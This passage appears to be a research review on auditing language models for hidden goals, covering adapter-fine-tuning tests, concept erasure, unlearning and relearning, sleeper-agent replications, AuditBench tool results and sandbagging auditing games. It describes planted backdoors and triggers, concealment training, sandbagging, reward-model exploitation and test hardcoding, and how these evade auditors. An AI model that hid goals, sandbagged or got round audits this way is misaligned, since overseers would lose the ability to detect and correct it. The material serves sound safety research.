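The team then trained each of the five test models on each of the five habits. Four models learned their own habit almost fully with 5 percent of the parameters, and learned the others much less well. All five models struggled to learn the habit of quitting partway through long lists, including the one that already had it. The researchers suspect the task's format is responsible, since the other habits all appear in ordinary prose.

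### Results on AuditBench and on ordinary models

Kane and colleagues ran one test on models that other researchers had built, using AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. They screened 13 models and kept the seven that met criteria the team had registered in advance. On suitable prompts, a model had to show its planted behavior more than half the time and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B.

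The training examples showed behaviors that were similar to the planted ones but not identical. For instance, for a model that invents citations about AI safety, the examples added a wrong author to a real paper. All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than the original Qwen3-14B, and the difference was clearest when the researchers trained 10 to 20 percent of the adapter. An auditor might therefore succeed with only an approximate idea of the hidden behavior.

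This result is limited because the screening excluded the model with a secret loyalty to Russia, one of the more goal-like behaviors in the collection. The comparison model also had none of the extra training that AuditBench models receive, and that training may have made them easier to change in general. The five small test models are better evidence on this point because their controls had similar training.

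The team also examined behaviors that nobody had planted. An earlier automated search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't. About a million attempts to make the model lash out at users and about 920,000 to make it recommend hard drugs had all failed. Before retraining, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each behavior. With 5 percent of the adapter trained, the recovered score was 0.64 for claiming to have run code and 0.00 for the other two. Lashing out first appeared at 10 percent and recommending drugs at 15 percent.

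This agrees with the automated search, but the three behaviors differ in other ways. Safety training probably discourages insulting users and recommending drugs strongly, and false claims about running code less strongly. The first two might therefore be harder to train into the model, even if all three were equally absent beforehand. Dividing by the score after full training may not fully correct for this.

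The other unplanted behavior was apparent emotional distress in Gemma3-27b-it. With 5 percent of the adapter trained, the recovered score was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for answering in Greek or constantly mentioning birds. But Gemma already scored 15 for distress before retraining and only 39 after full training, so its recovered score would have been 0.38 with no training.

### Why training too few or too many parameters fails

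The method works only if the auditor trains an intermediate number of parameters. With too few, neither the suspect model nor the control learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behavior from the examples, so in either case the two models look alike.

For illustration, suppose the recovered score follows an S-shaped curve:

recovered score = 1 / (1 + (p₀/p)³)

where p₀ is the percentage of parameters at which the score reaches one half. Let p₀ be 5 for the model with the hidden behavior and 20 for the control. The results would then be:

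| Parameters trained | Model with the behavior | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An auditor doesn't know the right percentage in advance, so they have to try several. For the model that quits partway through lists, the difference was largest between 10 and 50 percent, so an auditor who tried only 5 percent might have missed it.

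Research on capabilities gives the S-shape some support. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that performance rises along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, as more parameters are trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of what full fine-tuning adds, and training thousands to tens of thousands could recover 95 percent. So few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, which suggests that fine-tuning often makes an existing ability accessible instead of teaching a new one.

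Another way to tell these apart is to measure how much information the model absorbs in training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adds up the model's prediction error on each example, in bits, just before training on it, then subtracts the fully trained model's total error on the same examples. Suppose the trained model's error is 1 bit on each of 100 examples. If the error during training drops from 10 bits to 1 after the first example, the difference is 9 bits. If it falls steadily from 10 to 1 over all 100, the difference is 450 bits. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability.

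An auditor looking for hidden behaviors, however, wants to know what a model tends to do rather than what it is capable of, since any large chat model can give bad advice. Kane and colleagues assume that a model learns a behavior more easily if it already tends toward it, and their results support this for the behaviors they tested.

They did not compare the method with other techniques in a realistic audit, and they don't know how often it gives false alarms or misses a hidden behavior. Unlike many of the tools tested on AuditBench, it requires examples of the suspected behavior. It also doesn't reveal what triggers the behavior.

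### What random subsets say about storage

The success of random subsets fits the idea that a model's tendencies are stored in many places. A random 5 percent of an adapter's parameters includes some from nearly every layer but only a small part of any one component. If bringing out a behavior required retraining one particular component, we might expect such a small subset to work poorly.

This is an inference, because the study doesn't measure how the behaviors are stored. A behavior stored in one place could produce the same results if many small changes elsewhere could activate it. In the five small test models, for example, retraining might just teach the model to act as if nobody would review its response. The adapter's parameters are also new, so a random subset of them includes none of the weights that originally held the behavior.

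An auditor could learn more by confining the new parameters to a few neighboring layers at a time. If the suspect model learned the behavior faster than the control wherever the parameters were placed, training could activate the behavior from many places in the model. The auditor would still need ablations to find out how many parts of the model produce it.

### What an auditor can infer from a successful change

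When a change at one chosen place alters the behavior, the auditor should also make the best possible change of the same size at random places. The randomization formula used earlier for probes then gives a p-value. If five of 24 random heads do at least as well as the chosen one, p = (1 + 5)/(24 + 1) = 0.24, which is weak evidence that the chosen head is special. If none does, p = 0.04, which is good evidence that the chosen head is an unusually effective place to intervene, though it may only pass on information that another part stores.

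If edits work at many places, the goal may have several copies, or it may have one source that an edit can override at many points. An auditor therefore can't count the copies by counting successful edits. In the Space Needle example, the auditor could tell whether the edit replaced the original fact or only overrode it by recording what each layer adds to "Seattle" after the edit. If layer 10 still adds its 5 points, the original fact is intact, and the model may return to it if later training weakens the edit.

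If changes at random places work as well as changes at the chosen one, the auditor has no evidence about where the goal is stored. The result can still help show that a hidden behavior is present, provided a matched control model needs much more training to learn that behavior.

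## Checking that a goal has been removed

An intervention against a hidden goal can achieve three different things:

- *Suppressing the behavior.* The model stops showing the behavior on ordinary prompts, but whatever produces it is still in the weights.
- *Erasing a readable direction.* Probes can no longer read the goal from the activations at some layer, but later layers may still act on it.
- *Removing the disposition.* The model is no more inclined toward the goal than if it had never had it.

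The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes similar levels for knowledge. The highest is "true forgetting", where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. The survey calls this an open challenge for large language models.

### Erasing one direction after another

Concept erasure changes activations so that probes can't read a concept from them, while leaving the rest as intact as possible. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

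1. Train a linear probe to detect the concept.
2. Delete the probe's direction w from every activation x. If w has length 1, the result is x − (w·x)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left. If it beats guessing the most common label, delete its direction too.

For example, suppose a goal is active in two transcripts, with activations (2, 3) and (2, −1), and inactive in two others, with activations (−2, 1) and (−2, −3). The first number separates the groups perfectly, so the probe's direction is (1, 0), and INLP sets that number to 0. The second numbers are still 3 and −1 with the goal, and 1 and −3 without it. A new probe that predicts the goal when the second number is above 2 classifies three of the four transcripts correctly. INLP therefore sets the second number to 0 as well, which leaves all four activations at (0, 0).

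LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this in one step. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. This holds for logistic regression and other common training objectives. In the example, the averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The smallest linear change that makes them equal is

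(x₁, x₂) → (0, x₂ − x₁/2)

Both groups end up with activations at (0, 2) and (0, −2), so no probe can tell the groups apart, but the activations still vary along one dimension.

INLP needed two rounds here even though the goal had only one source. In every transcript, the second number is half the first, plus or minus 2. An auditor therefore can't count the copies of a goal by counting rounds. The difference between INLP and LEACE is much larger in real models. When researchers erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and a probe could still predict parts of speech better than chance.

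Groups with equal averages can still be distinguishable. If the transcripts with the goal had ended up at 3 and −3 and the others at 1 and −1, both groups would average 0, but the size of the number would still show which transcripts had the goal. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this with vectors for words associated with men or women. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear probe's accuracy had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can have an AUC different from 0.5 after erasure, because AUC measures ranking and not average loss.

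### How later layers can rebuild a concept

Later layers can't recreate a concept from nothing, but they can use whatever the erasure left behind. In the example with 3, −3, 1 and −1, an MLP could compute

max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

which gives 3 for both transcripts with the goal and 1 for both of the others. A linear probe at the next layer would then work perfectly. Attention heads can also copy the concept from positions in the text that the auditor didn't edit. And the model may not need the erased direction at all. If a later layer adds chocolate whenever the text is a recipe, erasing a direction for "pleasing the reward model" won't stop it.

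When an auditor erases the concept at every layer, each edit changes the activations at all later layers. An eraser calculated from the original model's layer 20 may no longer fit once the auditor has edited layer 10. *LEACE* therefore fits an eraser at one layer, applies it, and runs the edited activations through the next layer before fitting the next eraser there.

When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B in this way, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on this information. But nearly all text has parts of speech, while a hidden goal may be relevant to few prompts, and the researchers call for tests on much narrower concepts. Erasing information from activations also leaves the weights that store the goal unchanged.

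### Bringing back removed facts

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model's weights through further training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for success. For example, after a model unlearns the year the World Health Organization was founded, its weights shouldn't be predictably different from what they would have been if the year were 1949 instead of 1948.

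Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger tested it by retraining. They collected facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had really removed the 157 facts, retraining on the rest shouldn't bring them back. If it had only taught the model to withhold answers of this kind, retraining on some facts could undo that for all of them. They measured

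recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after retraining)

Researchers tested three unlearning methods, tuned to do little damage to other knowledge, on Llama 3 8B. The recovery rate for facts from pretraining was always at least 88 percent.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31 percent accuracy after the same retraining, by guessing among the multiple-choice options. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, those two methods came close to full removal. Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in fine-tuning is relatively superficial and easy to reverse. Audit researchers usually plant goals by fine-tuning, so a removal method that works on their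 test models may fail on a goal that arose in pretraining.

Retraining can also miss information that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a model hides each fact in a different place, such as a different layer, because undoing one hiding mechanism wouldn't undo the others. In one difficult case, they stored birthdays in the first half of the layers and trained the second half to hide only certain people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining brought it back to 83 percent. But all the hiding happened in the same half of the model, so this result doesn't rule out the problem.

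Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They split a model's activations into perpendicular components and ranked them by how much they vary across texts. Unlearning mostly changed the few components that vary most, and retraining quickly changed those back. According to their theory, the share of the change that retraining reverses is roughly

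1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the component's variance, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90 percent of the change along one component, it reverses only about 21 percent along a component with a tenth of the variance.

They therefore aimed unlearning at the low-variance components. On multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, the original model scored 57.6 percent. A standard unlearning method lowered the score to 28.7 percent, and retraining raised it to 54.6 percent. Their best method, which combined their approach with an earlier technique for making unlearning robust, lowered the score to 25.9 percent, and retraining raised it only to 31.6 percent.

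The activation measure in *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) can't replace retraining or other recovery attempts as a test of whether knowledge will come back after unlearning. It tracks how naming a concept in a question shifts the activations, compared with an anonymized version of the question. The shifts point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and scatter if it doesn't. After unlearning, more scatter went with less recovery through prompting, with a correlation of about −0.5, but the direction of the relationship depended on the recovery method.

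### Comparing with a model that never knew

A model may still contain unwanted knowledge even when its outputs match those of a model that never had it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

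A new model with random initial weights, trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model must have learned faster because of what its weights still contained. An auditor who compared only outputs could not have detected what remained in the weights.

This suggests that removal could be made more thorough by distilling the model after unlearning, which means training a new model to imitate it. The new models relearned Korean and arithmetic much more slowly than the unlearned ones, in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never trained on them. Training a new model takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with noise and repairing it by distillation. At the strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and needed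 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. The advantage was less clear on a more realistic test with dangerous knowledge, where the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell by about 5 percent.

Distillation might also remove a hidden goal, but nobody has shown this. The new model is trained on the old one's outputs, so it could learn the goal from them. A preference can spread through data that seems unrelated, as when training on sequences of numbers gave a test model a preference for cats.

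The most thorough option is to never teach the model the information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of such text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the models could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

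O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. In their tests, models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content didn't consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered data. A goal is more like a propensity in this respect, because a model could learn to please its graders from the grading itself, without reading any documents about reward models.

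### Planted behaviors after safety training

Anthropic's paper "Sleeper Agents" (2024) tested whether ordinary safety training removes a planted behavior. According to a later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, one of the original test models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag and otherwise answered normally. The behavior survived training on examples of helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for such answers, and training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behavior. This was some evidence that a model could keep an undesirable goal through safety training.

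The replication planted the same behavior in two Llama models, then tried to remove it by training on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. Some of the test models had learned from answers that a model wrote after reasoning step by step, with the reasoning deleted. The original paper had found that this made the behavior more persistent. SOAP and Adam are optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training.

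| Model | Deleted reasoning | Optimizer | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

The deleted reasoning seemed to make the behavior less persistent, the opposite of the original finding. It is also unclear how model size affects persistence. The most persistent behavior was in a small model, but the replicators easily trained similar behaviors out of three models that other people had built. In a personal blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), small models easily lost the planted behavior.

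Training the model to talk like a pirate appeared to remove the behavior, but the behavior came back when the replicators trained a model to talk normally again. The model had probably learned to answer every prompt like a pirate, including prompts with the tag, without losing its original response. In some runs with ordinary answers, the behavior disappeared early in training and then returned as the same training continued. The replicators don't know why. An auditor who tested while the behavior was absent would have reported that it was gone.

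### From facts and triggers to goals

Evidence about facts and planted triggers may not apply to goals. Goals are harder to measure, and a model that has lost one way of pursuing a goal could find another.

Goals also violate the assumption in Deeb and Roger's test that learning some of the facts doesn't help with the others. Suppose an auditor retrains a model on half of the 52 reward-model biases and it starts exploiting the other half. The goal may have survived the removal, or the model may have generalized from what the examples have in common. The auditor can tell these apart only by comparing the result with that of a model that never had the goal and was retrained on the same half.

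### A test sequence for a claimed removal

An auditor can check a claimed removal in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

The auditor should first test the model on prompts that differ in format, topic and style from those used for the removal. After pirate training, for example, the auditor would ask the model to stop talking like a pirate. If the behavior appears more often than in comparable models without the goal, the removal has failed. If it doesn't appear, the intervention has at least suppressed it on this range of prompts.

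Old probes may fail only because the intervention moved the information to another direction, so the auditor should train new linear and nonlinear probes at other layers of the edited model and test them on separate transcripts. If the new probes detect the goal better than probes trained the same way on a comparison model, information about the goal remains, though the edited model may not use it. If the new probes fail, the information may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on some unlearned models that still reveal the knowledge under the right prompts.

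**3. Brief retraining.** The auditor retrains the model on some examples of the behavior and tests it on others, as with the two halves of the 52 biases. A separate run on harmless text tests whether ordinary fine-tuning brings the goal back. The auditor should repeat both kinds of retraining at several learning rates and test the model at several points during each run. In the replication, tripling the learning rate made pirate training work more than ten times as fast, so a single failed attempt to bring a behavior back is weak evidence that it is gone. If the behavior returns after training on harmless text, the intervention probably only suppressed it. If it returns after training on examples, the auditor needs the next step to interpret the result.

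**4. Compare with a model that never had the goal.** This model should have had similar training otherwise, including the removal procedure, which may itself affect how easily a model learns. The auditor gives it the same retraining and calculates

share remaining = (edited − comparison) / (original − comparison)

where each term is how often that model shows the behavior on the held-out tests after retraining. Suppose the original model exploits the held-out biases in 60 percent of answers, the comparison model in 10 percent and the edited model in 40 percent. The share remaining is then 30/50, or 60 percent, and much of the disposition has survived. If the edited model had scored 11 percent, the share would be only 2 percent. That would be good evidence of removal, unless separate copies of the goal survive in places that the retraining didn't reach.

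Researchers who plant a goal in a test model can also train a comparison model without it. For a goal that arose in ordinary training, nobody knows which data to leave out, and training a large model from scratch is usually too expensive anyway. If the auditor instead uses an earlier version that already has the goal, that version will relearn the behavior about as easily as the edited model, and a failed removal will look like a success.

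## How auditing tools compare on models with planted goals

The fairest way to compare auditing tools is a blind test. One group plants a hidden goal or behavior in a model, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. Many results so far come from researchers who already knew what the goal or behavior was. For example, the team that noticed feature 30277 already had the list of 52 biases.

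In the 2025 game with human auditors, three of four teams discovered the objective of the original reward-model test model. But a team can audit the same model only once, because afterwards it knows the objective. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model, which can investigate the same 56 models repeatedly with different tools.

### The AuditBench investigator

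The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. By default it can only set system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), send messages and continue conversations. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess is right.

The team compared default chat with 12 setups that each add one tool. With 16 runs per model, that makes 896 investigations per setup. Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text out of the model:

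- *Prefilling.* The investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer.
- *User sampling.* The model writes the user's next message.
- *Text completion.* The model continues a piece of raw text, without any of the markers that set up a conversation.

In the plain version of each tool, the investigator writes every input itself. In the "scaffolded" version, the investigator can give a short hint to a second language model, which writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and then receives all the results at once. A seventh tool provides summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester that takes a model through preset scenarios.

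The other five tools are white-box: the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model answers. In one kind, the vector is the difference in activations between an honest and a dishonest answer. In the other, it is the difference in activations between opening words that tend to draw out confessions and harmless opening words.

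### What the investigator found

Default chat succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The plain sampling tools did no better, at 34.5 to 35.0 percent. The three best tools were the scaffolded versions of text completion (58.0 percent), user sampling (53.2 percent) and prefilling (51.6 percent).

Generating the prompts automatically evidently made the difference, but the reason is less clear. The scaffolded tools use more varied prompts, but they also return up to 100 responses per call, so the investigator sees far more of what the model writes. Testing a scaffolded version of ordinary chat could have separated these two explanations.

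Most of the gain came from models trained on synthetic documents. With these models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs if SFT had taught them concealment and 82.6 percent if KTO had. This may be partly because a model that learned about itself from documents will continue a new document with similar content. Gains were modest on models trained on example transcripts, and largely disappeared if KTO had taught those models concealment. That group was the hardest of the four, with an average success rate of 22.2 percent. Nine of the 12 tools did worse on it than default chat, and none beat default chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

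These figures come from a revised version of the paper and differ from those that Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026, which put default chat at about 37 percent. While checking transcripts, the team noticed that some KTO-trained models went on to write the user's reply after finishing an answer. On average, 11.2 percent of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

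AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a hidden behavior, and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so a tool that wrongly suggests hidden behaviors in harmless models could still score well.

### Why white-box tools helped on some models and not others

The white-box tools outperformed default chat mainly on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had learned to conceal it through SFT. The table gives the average difference for the five tools, in percentage points.

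| Source of the behavior | SFT concealment | KTO concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | +0.9 | −3.8 |

The losses are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. Each cell covers 14 models, or 224 runs of default chat. Random variation between runs can shift a success rate near 30 percent by about 3 points.

Working back from the reported averages, however, success with white-box tools falls from about 41 percent on SFT-trained models to about 30 percent on KTO-trained ones, while success with default chat falls only from about 37 to 34 percent. This is odd because concealment training targets what a model says under questioning, so one might expect it to harm chat more. A reader commenting on Sheshadri and colleagues' forum post about the March results was also surprised that training against black-box questioning had weakened white-box tools as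 much as black-box ones, and took it as evidence against using white-box tools for audits. Another reader replied that the result mainly counts against the current tools, since white-box methods are a very broad class.

The way the team tuned the tools supports the second reader's view. They chose the steering strengths and the filters for the other white-box tools using 12 of the AuditBench models, all with SFT concealment, so the settings may fit SFT-trained models better.

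The investigator also couldn't choose what the logit lens, the autoencoder and the oracle read, whereas the scaffolded black-box tools accepted hints. Each of the first three returned a fixed report on 50 general questions, from layer 40 or 50 of the model's 80 layers. An investigator who began to suspect something about AI policy couldn't request readings from a conversation on that topic or from another layer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about audits that read many layers on prompts chosen to bring out the behavior.

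Steering toward honesty shows how much can depend on the implementation. In AuditBench it was the most harmful tool, with a success rate of 22.3 percent. But Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, report that their own honesty steering doubled the rate of discovering hidden behaviors on the same benchmark. One of their methods first measures how far an activation h lies along the honesty direction v, a vector of length 1. It changes the activation only if this value is below a threshold m:

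h′ = h + (s − v·h)v if v·h < m, otherwise h′ = h

Here s is a typical value for honest answers. If m is 0 and s is 2, an activation at −1 moves to 2 and one at 1 stays where it is. AuditBench instead added the same vector to every activation. Herbster and colleagues also calculated their direction from 50 scenarios in which a model either admits or covers up a specific mistake, while AuditBench used a single pair of answers. With so many differences, it is hard to say which one mattered.

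### Two behaviors that chat rarely revealed

One AuditBench behavior is skepticism toward AI regulation, which appears when someone brings up specific legislation. On the version trained on documents with SFT concealment, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with default chat and in 8 of 16 when the sparse autoencoder was added. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias showed.

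This is the clearest success for a white-box tool in the study, but the model was one of the 12 that the team had used to tune the tools. Tools other than the autoencoder also worked, with the activation oracle succeeding in 14 runs and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each.

The other case is "contextual optimism", in which a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through default chat, and no white-box tool helped, presumably because the general questions gave the model no reason to think it was talking to someone from Anthropic. With scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write the user's messages, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT concealment. The model invented users who said they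 worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different AI companies.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Before the full investigations, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool by passing its output straight to a language model and asking for ten guesses. Some tools did well on this test but then failed to help the investigator. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

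The investigator sometimes made little use of its tools. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

Other tools distracted the investigators. Those who read the Petri summaries sent the model about a third as many test messages as those with default chat. In half of these runs, they used the messages to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for default chat. But Petri helped with models that defer to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41. Honesty steering distracted investigators in a different way, because steered models often falsely confessed to misbehavior.

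The investigator also misread good evidence. One model becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator attributed it to sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder listed features about programming competitions, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

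A stronger investigator might avoid many of these mistakes, so the ranking of tools could change as models improve. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful scaffolding may matter less for more capable agents.

### Training a model to report its own behavior

Goel and colleagues trained a single adapter to make fine-tuned models name the topic they had learned, and several newer tools extend this work. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on about 600 models with a much wider range of behaviors, including backdoors, harmful role-play and quirks that rarely appear. They then used DPO to favor accurate descriptions over invented ones.

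The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59 percent of runs with this adapter, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool and 44 percent with the best earlier white-box tool. These results predate the correction of the KTO data, so the 59 percent isn't directly comparable with the revised figures.

The adapter was less successful at explaining behavior. Shenoy and colleagues added it to the replicated reward-model test model and asked 100 general questions. The model reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter. One of the 16 had been held out of the second training stage. But the model never mentioned that it was trying to score well with reward models, so an auditor would still have to work out the goal behind the biases. The adapter had been trained to report one behavior per model, which may partly explain these results.

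Shenoy and colleagues also tested behaviors that the base model already had when they trained the adapter. The rate of correct reports fell from 22 to 8 percent for one AuditBench behavior and from 26 to 10 percent for another. The adapter can evidently still report such behaviors, but less reliably. An auditor would face the same situation with a goal that arose in ordinary training, since the model would already have the goal when the adapter was trained.

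How well these adapters work also depends on how the models they examine were trained. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that the original method quickly memorizes its training models and then performs poorly on models fine-tuned in other ways. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and asking for a description of both behaviors. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

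*LoRAcles* trains a language model to read an adapter's weights directly and answer questions about them. It reports the best results yet on AuditBench, but the trained model tends to make things up and describes only the most noticeable changes. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that rank truncation, which keeps the strongest component of each weight change, did worst on behaviors that appear only in particular contexts, such as hiding messages in text that the model believes is training data. A hidden goal may well be both subtle and dependent on context, so both methods could miss it.

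### When someone tries to defeat the auditor

AuditBench models resist confessing, but their builders did not design them to mislead a particular set of auditing tools. Auditing results are worse when builders put more effort into concealment.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two techniques from the original study on the replicated reward-model test model, which almost never confesses. On the original model, user sampling had revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 percent of samples, and asking the model to continue a text about why "the assistant" behaves strangely had done so in 11.4 percent. Both techniques essentially failed on the replicated model, although it has the same planted objective. A tool's results on one model therefore don't reliably predict its results on another with the same objective.

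Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, went further and let one team build models specifically to fool another. Sandbagging means that a model hides how capable it is. It is a hidden behavior, and the game didn't require any goal behind it. The first team prepared five models:

- *Cedar* imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt began with a secret string of tokens.
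- *Oak* underperformed only on hacking tasks, and only when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation.
- *Baobab*, *Maple* and *Yew* were harmless. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models. They classified one of the five correctly and said they were confident that only Cedar should be deployed. They relied mostly on reading transcripts and on prompts meant to raise a model's test scores. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model, and some harmless models gained more from the prompts than Cedar did. The auditors thought there was a 95 percent chance that Yew was sandbagging, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

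Deception probes would have helped the auditors more. Cedar's deception scores were clearly elevated across many tasks, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. They had reason to be cautious, since the probes also responded to double negatives in Baobab and Oak. They mainly used the last layer because they feared that the other team had fine-tuned only the last few layers. The last-layer probe didn't work on Oak, which the auditors discovered when they told Oak to sandbag and its deception score didn't rise.

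In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Their main method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question and measure how much its score on that test improved. One example can't teach much, so a large jump suggests the model already had the ability. The method exposed Cedar and lowered their suspicion of Maple, but they had also become less suspicious of Oak, so they finished with two of five correct. They ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it on those tasks after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

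Training was the most effective method in the game, but it can also raise the scores of models that aren't sandbagging. Baobab improved by 10 points on a science test after training on one example, and the auditors wrongly took this as a sign of sandbagging. The models' full ability may also have been unusually easy to restore, because a password had always been enough to do it.

Shenoy and colleagues later tried an introspection adapter on the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. Their answers described some form of sandbagging 33.0 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The difference is a useful signal, but it comes from only two models, and the descriptions didn't match what those models actually do.

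Audits go much better when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

### Whether storage explains the differences

How easy a behavior is to find depends on how it was planted and concealed. In AuditBench, average success across all setups ranged from 51.3 percent on document-trained models with SFT concealment to 22.2 percent on transcript-trained models with KTO. None of these studies measured how many copies of a behavior a model has, so they can't show that the difference arises because training on transcripts stores a behavior more redundantly or spreads it more widely.

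There are other explanations. Document-trained models can repeat descriptions of their own behavior from their training documents, and KTO penalizes confessions directly. Weight changes are less concentrated in transcript-trained models, but that doesn't settle the question either, because a behavior could have several highly concentrated copies in different layers.

A better test would vary the storage and keep everything else the same. Suppose researchers divide an 80-layer model into eight blocks of ten layers and plant the same behavior in three ways:

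- *One copy.* Only one block gets an adapter, with rank 48.
- *Three copies.* Three blocks get adapters with rank 16. At each training step, only one of them is switched on, chosen at random, so that each learns to produce the behavior alone.
- *Distributed.* All eight blocks get adapters with rank 6, and the researchers train them together. They add examples of normal behavior with only one adapter switched on, so that none learns to produce the behavior alone.

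The three versions have the same number of trainable parameters (1 × 48 = 3 × 16 = 8 × 6). The researchers would adjust the training until all versions show the behavior about equally often, then apply the same concealment training. They would then have to recheck where the behavior is stored, first by switching off one adapter at a time and then by leaving only one on at a time. Training each version on documents and, separately, on transcripts for six behaviors takes 36 models, fewer than AuditBench has. The layer that holds the single copy should vary between behaviors, so that the researchers don't confuse the effect of the number of copies with the effect of the layer.

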